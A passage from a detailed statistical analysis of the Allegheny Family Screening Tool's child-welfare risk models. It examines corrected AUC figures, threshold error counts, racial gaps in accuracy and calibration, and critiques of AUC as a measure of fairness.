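They also had to revise their view of the alternatives. In January 2017 they had tried a random forest, which averages the results of hundreds of decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the variables. On the old split it had an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.77 for the regression, and they recommended adding a random forest flag for the riskiest 25% of cases. The table compares those figures with the corrected ones. The true positive rates are for a threshold that flags the top 25%.

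| Method | AUC, old split | AUC, corrected | True positive rate, old split | True positive rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with selected variables (Version 1 or its copy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 58% | 54% |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.77 | 77% | 58% |
| Logistic regression with all variables | – | 0.70 | – | 49% |
| Support vector machine | – | 0.77 | – | 57% |
| XGBoost | – | 0.80 | – | 61% |

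After the correction, the regression's AUC fell by about 3 points and the random forest's by 11. Both tests of the random forest drew on the same 46,503 screened-in records, so the better split probably caused most of its drop. The larger drop makes sense because a forest of deep trees with some 730 variables can isolate a household almost exactly, so it gains the most when a child in the test data has a sibling in the training data. A regression with 71 weights has little capacity to fit the details of one household. Before the correction, the random forest seemed to find almost a third more of the children who later entered placement than the regression did. Afterwards, its advantage was four percentage points.

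Chouldechova and colleagues maintained that finding the errors sooner would not have changed whether or how the county introduced Version 1. That is plausible, since a county willing to adopt a model with an AUC of 0.76 would probably have accepted one with an AUC of 0.74. The errors could have done more harm to the choice of Version 1's replacement.

The county also lowered its public figure, though apparently to the wrong number. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) gives the AUC at rollout as 70% and cites Chouldechova and colleagues for the correction in a footnote. In their results, 0.70 is the AUC of the logistic regression with all the variables, which the county never used. The copy, at 0.74, was the closest match to the tool in use. The county repeated the 70% in the April 2019 edition. Both editions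 also describe "the new model" as better than digital mammography in women without symptoms, but give no figures for either. Even with figures, an AUC for finding tumors would be little help in judging a hotline model, because the cases and the outcome are entirely different.

In their 2019 report on Version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues gave another account. They acknowledged that siblings had been on both sides of the split and that the original AUC was overstated. They put that AUC at between 76.9% and 78.3% and cited the 2017 table of results without race variables, but the overall figure in that table is 76.0%, with a confidence interval from 74.8% to 77.2%. Even the boosted model with race included reached only 77.3%. They also wrote that no individual child had appeared in both sets, which contradicts the 2018 paper. The 2018 version fits better with the original description of a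 random split of child-referral records. They did not mention the error in variable selection.

After the correction, the developers could still test the placement model only on children whom staff had screened in, because they could not see what would have happened if the others had been investigated. But call screeners use the score before anyone has decided whether to investigate. Chouldechova and colleagues reported that the models still performed well on children whom staff had screened out but investigated after a second call soon afterwards. They called this result preliminary, and these children are unusual because most screened-out referrals do not lead to a prompt second call and an investigation.

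### Four candidates for Version 2

For Version 2, the developers started with 82,211 child-referral records from April 2010 to July 2014 and kept the 45,801 in which staff had screened the child in. Each record had 451 variables. This time they assigned all the children in a referral to the same set, with 32,224 records for building the model and 13,577 for validating it. Because families differ in size, they also checked that the average number of children per referral was similar in both sets.

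They then compared logistic regression, the baseline, with a random forest of 500 trees, XGBoost with 1,000 trees, and LASSO. XGBoost adds trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

LASSO is a regression with a charge for complexity. Ordinary logistic regression looks for the weights that make the predictions match the observed outcomes as closely as possible. LASSO minimizes a sum of two parts:

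lack of fit + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₄₅₁|)

Here each b is the weight of one variable, and λ sets the size of the penalty on the weights. If λ is 0, the result is an ordinary regression. As λ rises, a variable keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds, and the other weights go to exactly zero. The method therefore selects variables and estimates their weights in one step, which replaced the two rounds of t-ratios in Version 1.

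The developers chose λ by cross-validation. They divided the building records at random into ten parts, fitted the model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. They looked for the λ with the best AUC, so in Version 2 they used AUC both to choose the model and to measure its fit. If they assigned records to the ten parts individually, siblings could again have ended up in both the fitting and the test data, which would tend to make λ too low and leave too many variables in the model. This would not inflate the published AUC, because the validation sample stayed separate throughout.

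| Measure | Logistic regression | LASSO | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 64.0% | 76.0% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| 95% confidence interval | 62.7 to 65.4% | 74.8 to 77.2% | 75.2 to 77.5% | 74.7 to 77.0% |
| Referrals flagged as high risk | 23.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% | 26.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 35.4% | 47.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% |
| True positive rate | 39.3% | 53.7% | 56.6% | 57.4% |

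Logistic regression had a much lower AUC than the other models. The developers did not explain why, but it was probably because they gave it hundreds of overlapping variables without constraining the weights. Because it was a weak baseline, LASSO's 12-point lead over it overstates the progress since Version 1. The AFST copy, which had an AUC of 0.74, is a better comparison. Version 2 scored about two points higher than the copy, though on a different validation sample and with different variables.

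That was also short of the 80% AUC the research team was aiming for, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' August 2018 answers. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.80 in the 2018 paper but only 0.758 here. One possible cause of the drop is the loss of the public benefits data and most of the behavioral health data, but the developers did not test this, and the split had also changed.

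The random forest had the highest AUC, but it led LASSO by less than half a point, far less than the margin of error on either figure. Vaithianathan and colleagues therefore based their choice on accuracy among the high-risk referrals, where the county's default rule applies, and on whether accuracy was similar for Black and non-Black children. By one of their measures, LASSO had the most similar accuracy for the two groups of any of the four models.

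The developers also preferred LASSO because its errors are easier to trace. A LASSO model is a list of 126 weights, so a programmer who sees a strange score can add up the terms and find the one responsible. This is much harder with a random forest, which has hundreds of linked trees. The county's data come from many separate databases whose definitions change over time, and such changes had already forced the developers to drop the public benefits records. Under those conditions, being able to check the model matters more than a few tenths of a point of AUC. At the threshold, the random forest would have caught slightly more of the referrals with a later placement, 56.6% against 53.7% for LASSO, by flagging slightly more families.

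### The high-risk threshold in numbers

The results for LASSO under the county's high-risk rule are easier to picture as counts. Out of 1,000 referrals like those in the validation sample:

| | Later placement | No placement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 113 | 125 | 238 |
| Not flagged | 98 | 664 | 762 |
| Total | 211 | 789 | 1,000 |

The 238 comes directly from the share of referrals flagged. About 113 of the 238 (47.6%) led to the placement of at least one child within two years. Those 113 are 53.7% of all referrals that led to a placement, so the total is about 211, and the rule did not flag the other 98.

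Slightly more than half of the flagged referrals did not lead to a placement, and almost half of the referrals that did were not flagged. The flag was still informative, because flagged referrals were more than three and a half times as likely to lead to a placement as unflagged ones (48% against 13%).

The 21% base rate is much higher than the 9% of children who entered placement in the county's earlier figures. These 1,000 are referrals that staff chose or were required to investigate, and a referral counts as a placement if any of its children entered placement. The table does not apply to 1,000 ordinary calls, where placements are rarer and the share of correct flags would probably be lower.

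Some of the 125 investigations were worthwhile even without a placement. A visit might turn up a serious problem that the family then solves with help, which would be a good result. Chouldechova and colleagues made a similar point about Version 1, that placement is only one of the reasons to investigate. The 98 would not have been closed automatically, because staff decide for themselves when there is no flag, except in the few cases under the low-risk rule. That rule covered about 41 of the 1,000 referrals, and about 3 of those led to a placement.

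The counts depend on whether one uses the text or the table of the Version 2 report, because their figures differ. In the text, Vaithianathan and colleagues write that LASSO flagged 25% of referrals, that around 43% of those flags were followed by a placement (the predictive value), and that the true positive rate was 55%. The corresponding figures in the table are 23.8%, 47.6% and 53.7%. For the random forest, the predictive value is 44.8% in the text and 47.6% in the table.

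The table is probably more reliable than the text. All four models were tested on the same referrals, so each set of figures should imply the same total number of placements. In the table, every model's figures imply about 211 per 1,000, but the text's figures for LASSO imply about 195. With the text's figures, the rule would flag 250 referrals, of which about 108 would lead to a placement and 142 would not, and it would miss about 88 placements. The general picture is the same, but 17 more of the flagged referrals would not lead to a placement.

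### No published figure for Version 3

Version 3 replaced this model in 2019, and neither the county nor the developers appear to have published an AUC, a predictive value or an error rate for it. The developers' project page lists methods reports for only the first two versions, and the county's current page on the tool gives no accuracy figure. A 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services plots Version 3 scores from July 2019 to December 2020 against the share of referrals that staff screened in, which shows staff decisions rather than the accuracy of the scores.

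The latest published AUC is therefore 76.0%, for Version 2, measured on children referred no later than July 2014. Chouldechova and colleagues warned in 2018 that a model's performance can decline as data and procedures change, and that the county would need to audit the scores and predictors constantly. They mentioned monthly reports to the county's leadership that included performance measures. If the county has continued those reports, it may well know how accurate Version 3 is.

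## What the developers reported for Black and non-Black children

The developers also calculated AUC separately for Black and non-Black children. Each AUC compares children only with others in the same group.

The Version 1 figures below come from the 2017 methods report published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, and the Version 2 figures come from Vaithianathan and colleagues.

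| Model | AUC, Black children (95% confidence interval) | AUC, non-Black children (95% confidence interval) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 placement, with race | 0.755 (0.737 to 0.772) | 0.769 (0.751 to 0.786) | 1.4 |
| Version 1 placement, with race, boosted | 0.765 (0.747 to 0.782) | 0.774 (0.756 to 0.791) | 0.9 |
| Version 1 placement, without race | 0.768 (0.749 to 0.787) | 0.806 (0.788 to 0.825) | 3.8 |
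| Version 1 re-referral, with race | 0.692 (0.675 to 0.709) | 0.749 (0.737 to 0.760) | 5.7 |
| Version 1 re-referral, with race, boosted | 0.712 (0.695 to 0.729) | 0.759 (0.747 to 0.771) | 4.7 |
| Version 1 re-referral, without race | 0.672 (0.654 to 0.689) | 0.734 (0.722 to 0.746) | 6.2 |
| Version 2 placement, without race | 0.744 (0.728 to 0.760) | 0.774 (0.756 to 0.791) | 2.9 |

Only the rows without race describe models that the county used.

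AUC is lower for Black children in every row, and the gap is widest for re-referral. While Version 1 was in use, staff saw whichever of the two scores was higher, so many of the scores they saw came from the re-referral model, which ranked Black children least well.

Vaithianathan and colleagues read the Version 2 figures (74.4% for Black children and 77.4% for non-Black children) as a sign that the tool was "slightly better" at predicting outcomes for non-Black children. If 1,000 non-Black children who entered placement were each paired with a non-Black child who did not, the child who entered placement would have the higher score in about 774 pairs. For Black children, the number would be about 744. "Slightly" seems fair for a difference of 30 pairs in 1,000, but the model also puts about 13% more pairs in the wrong order for Black children than for non-Black children.

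### Could the gaps be due to chance?

The two Version 2 intervals overlap slightly, between 75.6% and 76.0%, but this overlap isn't enough to conclude that the groups might have the same true value. For the true values to be equal, one group's estimate would have to be too low and the other's too high at the same time, which is less likely than either error alone.

A direct test uses the standard error of each AUC. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the published intervals imply standard errors of 0.80 points for Black children and 0.90 for non-Black children. The test divides the gap by the standard error of the difference:

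z = (77.35 − 74.42) / √(0.80² + 0.90²) = 2.93 / 1.20 ≈ 2.4

Researchers usually treat a z above 1.96 as statistically significant. If the model ranked both groups equally well, a gap this large in either direction would occur in about 1.5% of samples.

This calculation assumes that the records are independent, but they aren't. Chouldechova and colleagues counted 36,840 referrals behind the 76,964 records used for Version 1, or about 2.1 children per referral, and noted that placement outcomes within a referral are highly correlated. Two siblings who both enter foster care give much less information than two unrelated children. Vaithianathan and colleagues did not say how they calculated their intervals, but the widths are about what a standard formula gives for unrelated children.

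A rule of thumb for such samples is to multiply the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of children per referral and r is the correlation between them. With m at 2.1 and r at 0.5, the z of 2.4 falls to about 1.95, just under the usual cut-off. With r at 0.8, it falls to about 1.8. The same child can also appear in several referrals (the 82,211 records for Version 2 cover only 46,507 children), which weakens the test further. The gap is still more likely real than not, but the evidence is weaker than a z of 2.4 suggests. Resampling whole families instead of single records would give a better test.

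For Version 1, the strength of the evidence for a gap depends on the model. The 1.4-point gap for placement with race included has a z of about 1.1, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The 3.8-point gap for placement without race has a z of 2.8, which accounting for family ties could lower to around 2. For re-referral without race, z is 5.7, which is too high for family ties to explain.

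The sibling problem in the Version 1 data split also affects these figures, possibly by different amounts in each group. In more recent county data, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that referrals involving Black children tend to name more children than other referrals with similar scores. If that was also true earlier, more of the Black children in the validation sample had a sibling in the data used to build the model. Their AUC would then have been inflated more, and the true gap would be wider than published. Chouldechova and colleagues corrected the overall AUC but did not give corrected figures by race.

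### What including race did

The effect of race on the placement model looks strange. Leaving race out raised the AUC for both Black and non-Black children but lowered it for all children together, from 0.765 to 0.760. That overall figure is also lower than the AUC for either group (0.768 and 0.806).

This is possible because the overall AUC also counts mixed pairs, in which one child is Black and the other is not. With groups of these sizes and similar placement rates, about half of all pairs are mixed. An overall AUC of 0.760 would then mean that the model ranks the placed child higher in only about 73% of the mixed pairs. The same calculation for the model with race gives about 77%.

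A variable for the child's own race has the same value for every Black child, so it mainly moves one group's scores up or down relative to the other's. Including it can improve the ranking of pairs made up of one Black and one non-Black child, but there is no obvious reason why removing it should improve the ranking within both groups. More likely, the developers tested the two models on different random samples. The gap between the groups grew by 2.4 points when they left race out, but the standard error of that change is about 1.8 points, so it could easily be noise.

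In the re-referral model, including race raised the AUC by 2.0 points for Black children and 1.5 points for non-Black children. Both increases are small enough to be partly noise.

The racial makeup of the risk classes that call screeners would see gave the developers a more useful comparison for deciding whether to include race.

| Risk class in Version 1 | Share Black, model without race | Share Black, model with race |
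|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.3% | 15.0% |
| Medium | 32.7% | 33.4% |
| High | 41.0% | 40.1% |
| "Mandatory" screen-in | 51.4% | 56.3% |
| All classes | 37.1% | 37.1% |

The developers wrote that Black children were 2.66 times as likely to be in the mandatory class as in the low class, or 3.76 times with race in the model. Those ratios actually compare the Black share of each class, not a Black child's chance of being in each. The 2.66 is the Black share of the mandatory class (51.4%) divided by the Black share of the low class (19.3%).

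The chance of being placed in the mandatory class is easier to interpret and can be calculated from the same table. The model without race put 24% of referrals in that class, which works out to about 33% of Black cases and 19% of non-Black cases. If the class was the same size in the model with race, the figures there were about 36% and 17%. Leaving race out therefore narrowed the difference, but most of it remained.

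Leaving race out also made the model slightly less accurate. Without race, cases in the mandatory class were 12.3 times as likely to lead to placement within two years as those in the low class, compared with 14.1 times with race. Both models put the same share of cases linked to a child's death or near-death in the mandatory class. The developers saw a trade-off between concern about racial bias and a loss of precision, and recommended the model without race.

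Scores in daily use also differed by race. In its April 2019 answers, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that through the end of 2017, 47% of Black children and 39% of white children had received a score of 15 to 20. Scores of 1 to 9 went to 10% of Black children and 18% of white children. The county called the scores of Black children "slightly higher".

### An unclear figure for Version 2

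For Version 2, the developers published a comparison of high-risk flags by race, but its main figure has two possible meanings. The table gives 36.8% for LASSO, the method the county adopted, in a row labeled "Proportion of children flagged as high-risk who are black". In the text, Vaithianathan and colleagues describe the same row as "the share of black children who are identified as high-risk". A later sentence mixes up the two descriptions.

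Black children account for 36,302 of the 82,211 records, or 44%. If the label is correct, they make up a smaller share of flagged children than of all children, and the model flags them about a quarter less often than non-Black children. If the text is correct, the model flags 36.8% of Black children, compared with 24% of referrals overall, so it probably flags Black children more often than others.

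The text is probably right. If the label were right, Version 2 would have reversed the pattern in Version 1, where about a third of Black cases were in the mandatory class, and the developers would surely have mentioned that. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* also estimates a higher rate for Black households (33%) than for non-Black households (20%), though for a slightly later version.

### Why similar relative risks do not show calibration

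The same comparison includes relative risks, calculated within each racial group as the placement rate among flagged children divided by the rate among unflagged children.

| Method | Relative risk, Black children (95% confidence interval) | Relative risk, non-Black children (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.95 (1.71 to 2.22) | 1.70 (1.44 to 2.02) |
| LASSO | 3.10 (2.73 to 3.53) | 3.20 (2.70 to 3.73) |
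| Random forest | 2.72 (2.39 to 3.08) | 3.30 (2.81 to 3.88) |
| XGBoost | 2.54 (2.24 to 2.89) | 3.33 (2.84 to 3.91) |

Among both Black and non-Black children, those with a flag were about three times as likely to enter placement as those without one. The relative risks for the two groups were closest for LASSO. The developers concluded that the models were "not miscalibrated", in the sense that the relative risks were similar.

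Calibration by race usually concerns the placement rates themselves, and a ratio of two rates doesn't show how high either one is. Suppose that 46.5% of flagged Black children and 15% of unflagged Black children enter placement, a relative risk of 3.1. Suppose also that the rates for non-Black children are 32% and 10%, a relative risk of 3.2. These ratios match the published ones, but the placement rate among flagged children would be 14.5 percentage points higher for Black children than for non-Black children.

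Conversely, a perfectly calibrated score can have different relative risks in two groups if, for example, most of the unflagged children in one group score 15 to 17 and most of those in the other score below 5.

Elsewhere in the same report, Vaithianathan and colleagues described a calibration problem with all four methods. Positive predictive value differed slightly between the groups, which suggested that non-Black children were getting scores that were too high compared with those of Black children. The report doesn't give the predictive values by race, so the size of the difference in Version 2 is unknown.

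### Calibration in the 2018 paper

Chouldechova and colleagues also checked the calibration of their rebuilt copy of AFST Version 1, comparing Black children with white children rather than with all non-Black children.

Among children with a score of 20, 50% of Black children and 30% of white children entered placement. A white child with a 20 had about the same placement risk as a Black child with an 18. The model was also poorly calibrated at scores from 1 to 5. The random forest had smaller differences at the low end but a similar problem at the top. The developers ran the same checks by sex and by poverty and found no strong sign of bias.

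Relative to placement rates, the tool overstated the risk of white children, although critics have mostly worried that it overstates the risk of Black children. Correcting this would mean lowering the scores of high-scoring white children or raising those of Black children, and either change would widen the racial gap in who gets flagged. Chouldechova and colleagues said they might recalibrate the scores within each group, which would have brought race back into the calculation after the county had decided to leave it out. The later remark about Version 2 suggests that they did not recalibrate, or that recalibrating did not work.

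The result does not prove, however, that the tool was too lenient toward Black families. If caseworkers and judges remove Black children more readily than white children in equal danger, the 50% partly reflects that practice, and a score of 20 could mean the same level of danger in both groups. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledged that, because of racial differences in reporting, screening and investigation, the outcome the model predicts may be closer to actual maltreatment for some groups than for others.

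Version 3 shows a hint of the same pattern. In the 2026 journal version of their study, Rittenhouse and colleagues sorted GPS referrals into three bands by Version 3 score: 1 to 12, 13 to 17, and 18 to 20. In every band, referrals involving a Black child were more likely to lead to a removal within three months than those involving white children. This evidence is much weaker than the 2018 comparison because the bands are wide and a referral counts as a removal if any child on it is removed, so referrals that name more children have more chances to count. Staff also screened in a larger share of the referrals involving Black children, and removals usually follow an investigation.

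### Error rates by race

A model can rank children about equally well in two groups and still make different kinds of errors in each. Chouldechova and colleagues plotted ROC curves for five groups: Black, white, mixed-race, other and unknown. For the AFST copy, the curves of the four groups with a recorded race lay close together. The developers then marked the point on each curve for a threshold of 16, which flags the top 25% of cases and which they were considering for the next version. The points were well apart, so the same threshold gave considerably different false positive and false negative rates. (The false negative rate is the share of placed children whom the score does not flag.)

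The clearest difference was that mixed-race children had a significantly higher false positive rate. Chouldechova and colleagues warned that this could make it seem that the county investigates mixed-race families too much compared with white families. They plotted the error rates for Black and white children on a chart but did not give the numbers.

The AUCs for non-Black children may overstate how well the model ranked white children. A comparison of Black children with everyone else presumably counts children of unknown race as non-Black, and in the random forest their curve was the most distinctive of the five. If these children are unusually easy to rank, perhaps because the county knows little about their families and few of them enter placement, they could raise the non-Black AUC even if the model worked no better for white children than for Black children. The developers did not publish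 an AUC for white children alone.

Some difference in error rates is unavoidable when placement rates differ between groups. Alexandra Chouldechova, the lead author of the 2018 paper, had earlier shown why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), a study of scores that predict reoffending. For any group and any threshold,

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × true positive rate

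where p is the group's base rate and PPV is the positive predictive value. If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose the score has a PPV of 45% and a true positive rate of 55% in each of two hypothetical groups of 1,000 children. In the group with a base rate of 20%, 200 children enter placement and the score flags 110 of them. With a PPV of 45%, it flags about 244 children in all, so 134 of the 800 who stay at home are flagged, or 17%. In the group with a base rate of 10%, the score flags about 122 children, including 67 of the 900 who stay at home, or 7%.

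Chouldechova and colleagues found only modest differences in placement rates between racial groups in Allegheny County, so the unavoidable differences in error rates would be smaller than in this example. They cautioned that even small differences in placement rates can force significant trade-offs, and that correcting any one gap would make the tool worse by some other measure. They did not say which trade-off the county should make.

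## What AUC can and cannot show: the mathematical criticism

The developers used AUC to measure fit, choose a model and compare racial groups. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues object to all three uses. Their paper covers risk tools in criminal justice, child welfare and education, and names the AFST as an example. Three of the five authors worked at the ACLU, which also audited the AFST.

Critics argue that AUC does not measure accuracy, that it does not account for the choice of threshold or for calibration, and that similar AUCs in two racial groups do not show that a tool is fair. These points are all mathematically correct, but some matter much more than others for the AFST, partly because its developers also published figures other than AUC.

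### AUC and accuracy

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use ten cases to show that one model can have a higher AUC than another and still make more mistakes. The table lists the cases from lowest score to highest. A filled circle marks a case in which the outcome occurred, and each model classifies the cases to the right of the slash as high risk.

| Model | Cases, from lowest to highest score | AUC | Accuracy |
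|---|---|---|---|
| A | ○ ○ ○ ● ● / ○ ○ ● ● ● | 0.84 | 60% |
| B | ● ○ ○ ○ ○ / ● ● ● ● ○ | 0.64 | 80% |
| C | ○ ○ ○ ● ○ / ● ○ ● ● ● | 0.88 | 80% |
| D | ○ ○ ○ ○ / ● ● ● ● ○ ● | 0.84 | 90% |

Model B makes only two mistakes, but it gives the lowest score of all to a case with the outcome and the highest to a case without it. These two mistakes put 9 of the 25 pairs in the wrong order. Model A makes four mistakes, but they are all near the threshold, so they put only 4 pairs in the wrong order.

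The comparison of models A and B is weaker than it looks. The paper says that B remains more accurate than A if the threshold moves, but it moves A's threshold only one place to the left, which raises A's accuracy to 70%. Moving it two places raises A's accuracy to 80%, the same as B's. Models C and D do show that a model with a lower AUC can be more accurate, because D has a lower AUC and higher accuracy than C when both are at their best thresholds.

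The developers did blur the two ideas. In the Version 1 report, published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, they called AUC useful for judging "goodness of fit or predictive accuracy". *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (Baker, Bosch and colleagues, 2024), a direct reply to the criticism, points out that people often use "accuracy" loosely to mean how well a model works in general. It also objects to judging AUC by the standard of accuracy in the strict sense, on the grounds that strict accuracy weighs both kinds of error equally and is a poor measure when the outcome is rare.

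The high-risk rule in Version 2 of the AFST misclassified about 22% of referrals in the validation sample, so its accuracy was about 78%. Only 21% of referrals in the sample led to a placement, so a rule that never flagged anyone would have been right 79% of the time. By this measure, the county would have done slightly better without the tool. Neither side of the argument would accept that conclusion, which suggests that accuracy is the wrong replacement for AUC here.

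### What an AUC of 0.76 implies about errors

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also tabulate the average AUC for each error rate. If half of the cases have the outcome, the average AUC is 1 minus the error rate, so an error rate of 20% corresponds to an average AUC of 0.80, but if only a fifth of the cases have the outcome, it corresponds to 0.50. They use the table to infer that PATTERN, a tool that predicts reoffending by people leaving US federal prisons, has an average error rate of about 7.5% for violent offenses, based on its AUC of 0.77 to 0.78.

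The same method fails on the AFST. When 80% of cases lack the outcome, close to the 79% in the Version 2 sample, the table pairs an AUC of 0.77 with an error rate of 10%. The actual error rate at the high-risk threshold was more than twice that. The comparison is rough because the developers calculated AUC for children, while the error counts are for referrals. In reverse, the table gives an AUC of 0.43, which is worse than random scores, for an error rate of 22.5%.

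The table fails because it assumes that every arrangement of a given number of errors is equally likely. Under that assumption, a placed child whom the model misses is as likely to have the lowest score in the county as a score just under the threshold. Real models make more of their mistakes on borderline cases. Also, when the outcome is rare, most arrangements with this many errors flag hardly anyone and miss nearly every placement. The county's rule caught more than half of placements.

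Another problem with the 0.43 is that, like every value below 0.5 in the table, it comes from using the formula behind the table outside its range. The formula holds only when there are fewer errors than cases with the outcome. For example, with four cases, one of them with the outcome, and two errors, the formula gives an average AUC of 0.19, but averaging over every possible arrangement gives 0.5.

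AUC still does not measure error, so anyone who wants the AFST's error rate should take it from the published counts.

### Sampling noise

An AUC from a validation sample is an estimate, and Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues warn that it can be very uncertain when the sample is small or the outcome is rare. In their examples, which use samples of 500 and 1,000 cases, a model with an AUC of 0.65 could have an accuracy anywhere from 65% to 80%, depending on how rare the outcome is.

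The Version 2 validation sample had 13,577 records, and the 95% interval around its AUC of 76.0% extends only about 1.2 points either way. The outcome was also less rare than the critics thought. Vaithianathan and colleagues gave one of their candidate models a setting of 4.43 children without a placement for each child with one, which implies a placement rate of about 18%. The critics wrote that about 1 in 8 children in the sample were removed from home, a figure they took from the Version 1 report.

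Noise matters more for the smaller differences discussed earlier, between the racial groups and between LASSO and the two tree-based models.

Baker and colleagues defend AUC by noting that its confidence interval has a direct formula, but they are mistaken in saying that accuracy has none. Accuracy is a proportion, and statisticians have long had formulas for the uncertainty of a proportion.

### Thresholds and the cost of errors

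A county that sets a threshold is also deciding, whether it says so or not, how much worse it is to miss a child than to flag a family needlessly. The total cost of the errors at a given threshold is

cost = n₁ × C₁ × (1 − true positive rate) + n₀ × C₀ × false positive rate

where n₁ is the number of cases with the outcome, n₀ is the number without it, C₁ is the cost of missing one case, and C₀ is the cost of one wrong flag.

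Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues swapped n₁ and n₀ in their printed version of the formula, though their argument does not depend on the mistake. With both costs set to 1, the total should equal the number of errors. For 1,000 referrals under Version 2's high-risk rule, the formula above gives 98 missed placements plus 125 wrong flags, or 223, while the printed version gives about 400.

The formula shows which values the county's rule fits. Flagging nobody would miss all 211 placements. The rule avoids 113 of those misses at the price of 125 wrong flags, so it is the better choice if a missed placement is at least 1.1 times as bad as a wrong flag. Flagging everyone would avoid the remaining 98 misses but add 664 wrong flags, which is worthwhile only if a missed placement is more than about 6.8 times as bad. Someone who thinks it is ten times as bad should want a much lower threshold than 18.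 (This treats the flag as the final decision, which it is not.)

An AUC of 0.76 averages the tool's performance over every threshold, including ones that would flag 90% of families and that no county would use, so it does not show how well the tool performs at the thresholds where the county acts. Two models can have the same AUC while one performs much better at those thresholds.

In the Version 1 report, the developers discussed the harm that both kinds of error can do and acknowledged that the level of risk that justifies intervention is a value judgment. They did not say how heavily to weigh one kind of error against the other. A reader can work out a range like the one above only from the error rates.

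Those error rates are the best reply to the charge that AUC hid the choice. Vaithianathan and colleagues published the predictive value and the true positive rate for all four candidate models at the county's own thresholds. They also wrote that these measures mattered more to the county than general ones such as AUC, given how it planned to use the scores. That is close to what the critics recommend. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues say the developers used other measures besides AUC but do not discuss them.

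Baker and colleagues defend AUC more generally. To choose one model from several, developers need a single number to rank them by, and any single number leaves something out. If only part of the curve matters, they can calculate the area under that part, known as partial AUC. Developers also benefit from knowing how a model performs near the chosen threshold, not just at it, because conditions change after launch. This seems right for the AFST, since the county has moved its thresholds more than once.

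AUC also doesn't reflect how the base rate affects the share of flags that are correct. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, puts that share at about 70% for a model with an AUC of 0.70 if half of the people have the outcome, but at 10% if only 3% do.

The same kind of drop should occur when the AFST moves from its validation sample, where 47.6% of flagged referrals led to a placement, to the hotline. The Version 1 report gives a placement rate of just under 10% for all referrals, screened in or not. If Version 2's true and false positive rates stayed the same at that base rate, only about 27% of flagged referrals would lead to a placement.

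### Calibration

Halving every prediction leaves the AUC unchanged, but it can move cases into the wrong risk group if a tool's cut-offs are fixed. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues give the example of a model that ranks every case perfectly and sorts the cases into low, medium and high risk. After the halving, the AUC is still 1, but the medium-risk cases fall into the low-risk group and the high-risk cases fall into the medium-risk group.

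The example doesn't apply directly to the AFST, because its 1-to-20 scores are ranks. But a call screener still needs to know what a 20 means, which AUC cannot show. The developers published a chart that does show this, by giving placement rates for each score. Among children in the validation sample who scored 20, about 55% entered placement within two years. Baker and colleagues add that accuracy and other threshold-based measures also ignore calibration, so the remedy is to report calibration separately. The weakness of the Version 2 report is that its chart does not break down the rates by race.

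The halving example becomes serious when applied to race. If someone halved the scores of only one racial group, the order within each group would stay the same, and so would each group's AUC. But every child in that group would drop below many children in the other.

### Ranking children across racial groups

In a hypothetical example with four children, a Black child with a score of 20 entered placement and a Black child with a score of 15 stayed at home. A non-Black child with a score of 10 entered placement and a non-Black child with a score of 5 stayed at home. The AUC is 1, the maximum, within each group, but the Black child who stayed at home has a higher score than the non-Black child who entered placement. A threshold of 12 would flag both Black children and neither of the others.

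Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed a measure for this called cross-group AUC, or xAUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person from one group who has the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group who does not. Two groups have two xAUCs, depending on which group the person with the outcome comes from. In the example, xAUC is 1 when placed Black children are compared with non-Black children who stayed at home, and 0 when placed non-Black children are compared with Black children who stayed at home.

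They tested it on data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. They trained their own model on records of 6,167 people, and a high score from this model meant that a person was unlikely to reoffend. The within-group AUC was 0.737 for Black people and 0.701 for white people, which would suggest that the model worked slightly better for Black people. The cross-group figures were much further apart. A white person who did not reoffend ranked as safer than a Black person who committed a violent offense in 81% of pairs. With the races reversed, the figure was only 60%.

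That model was well calibrated in both groups, so good calibration does not prevent a large cross-group gap. One reason is that when the outcome is more common in one group, calibrated scores tend to be higher for that group, including for its members who never have the outcome. Kallus and Zhou therefore present the measure as a way to find possible problems, not as a test that a fair model must pass. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) lists the measure among several fairness criteria based on AUC, including equal AUC within each group.

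#### The published AUCs, taken apart

Kallus and Zhou also proved that the overall AUC is a weighted average of the within-group and cross-group figures. For the AFST it can be written as

AUC = pq × BB + (1 − p)(1 − q) × NN + p(1 − q) × BN + (1 − p)q × NB

Here p is the Black share of placed children and q is the Black share of children who stayed at home. BB and NN are the AUCs within the Black and non-Black groups. BN is the chance that a placed Black child scores higher than a non-Black child who stayed at home, and NB is the same chance for a placed non-Black child and a Black child who stayed at home.

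This is the calculation behind the earlier estimate that Version 1 without race ranked only about 73% of mixed pairs correctly.

The validation sample had 5,983 Black and 7,048 non-Black records. The report does not give placements by race for this sample, but if the rates were equal, p and q are both 0.46. Then 21% of all pairs are between two Black children, 29% are between two non-Black children, and the rest are mixed:

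0.760 = 0.21 × 0.768 + 0.29 × 0.806 + 0.50 × 0.73

The result depends little on the assumption of equal placement rates. If Black children had entered placement one and a half times as often as other children, the figure for mixed pairs would still be about 0.73.

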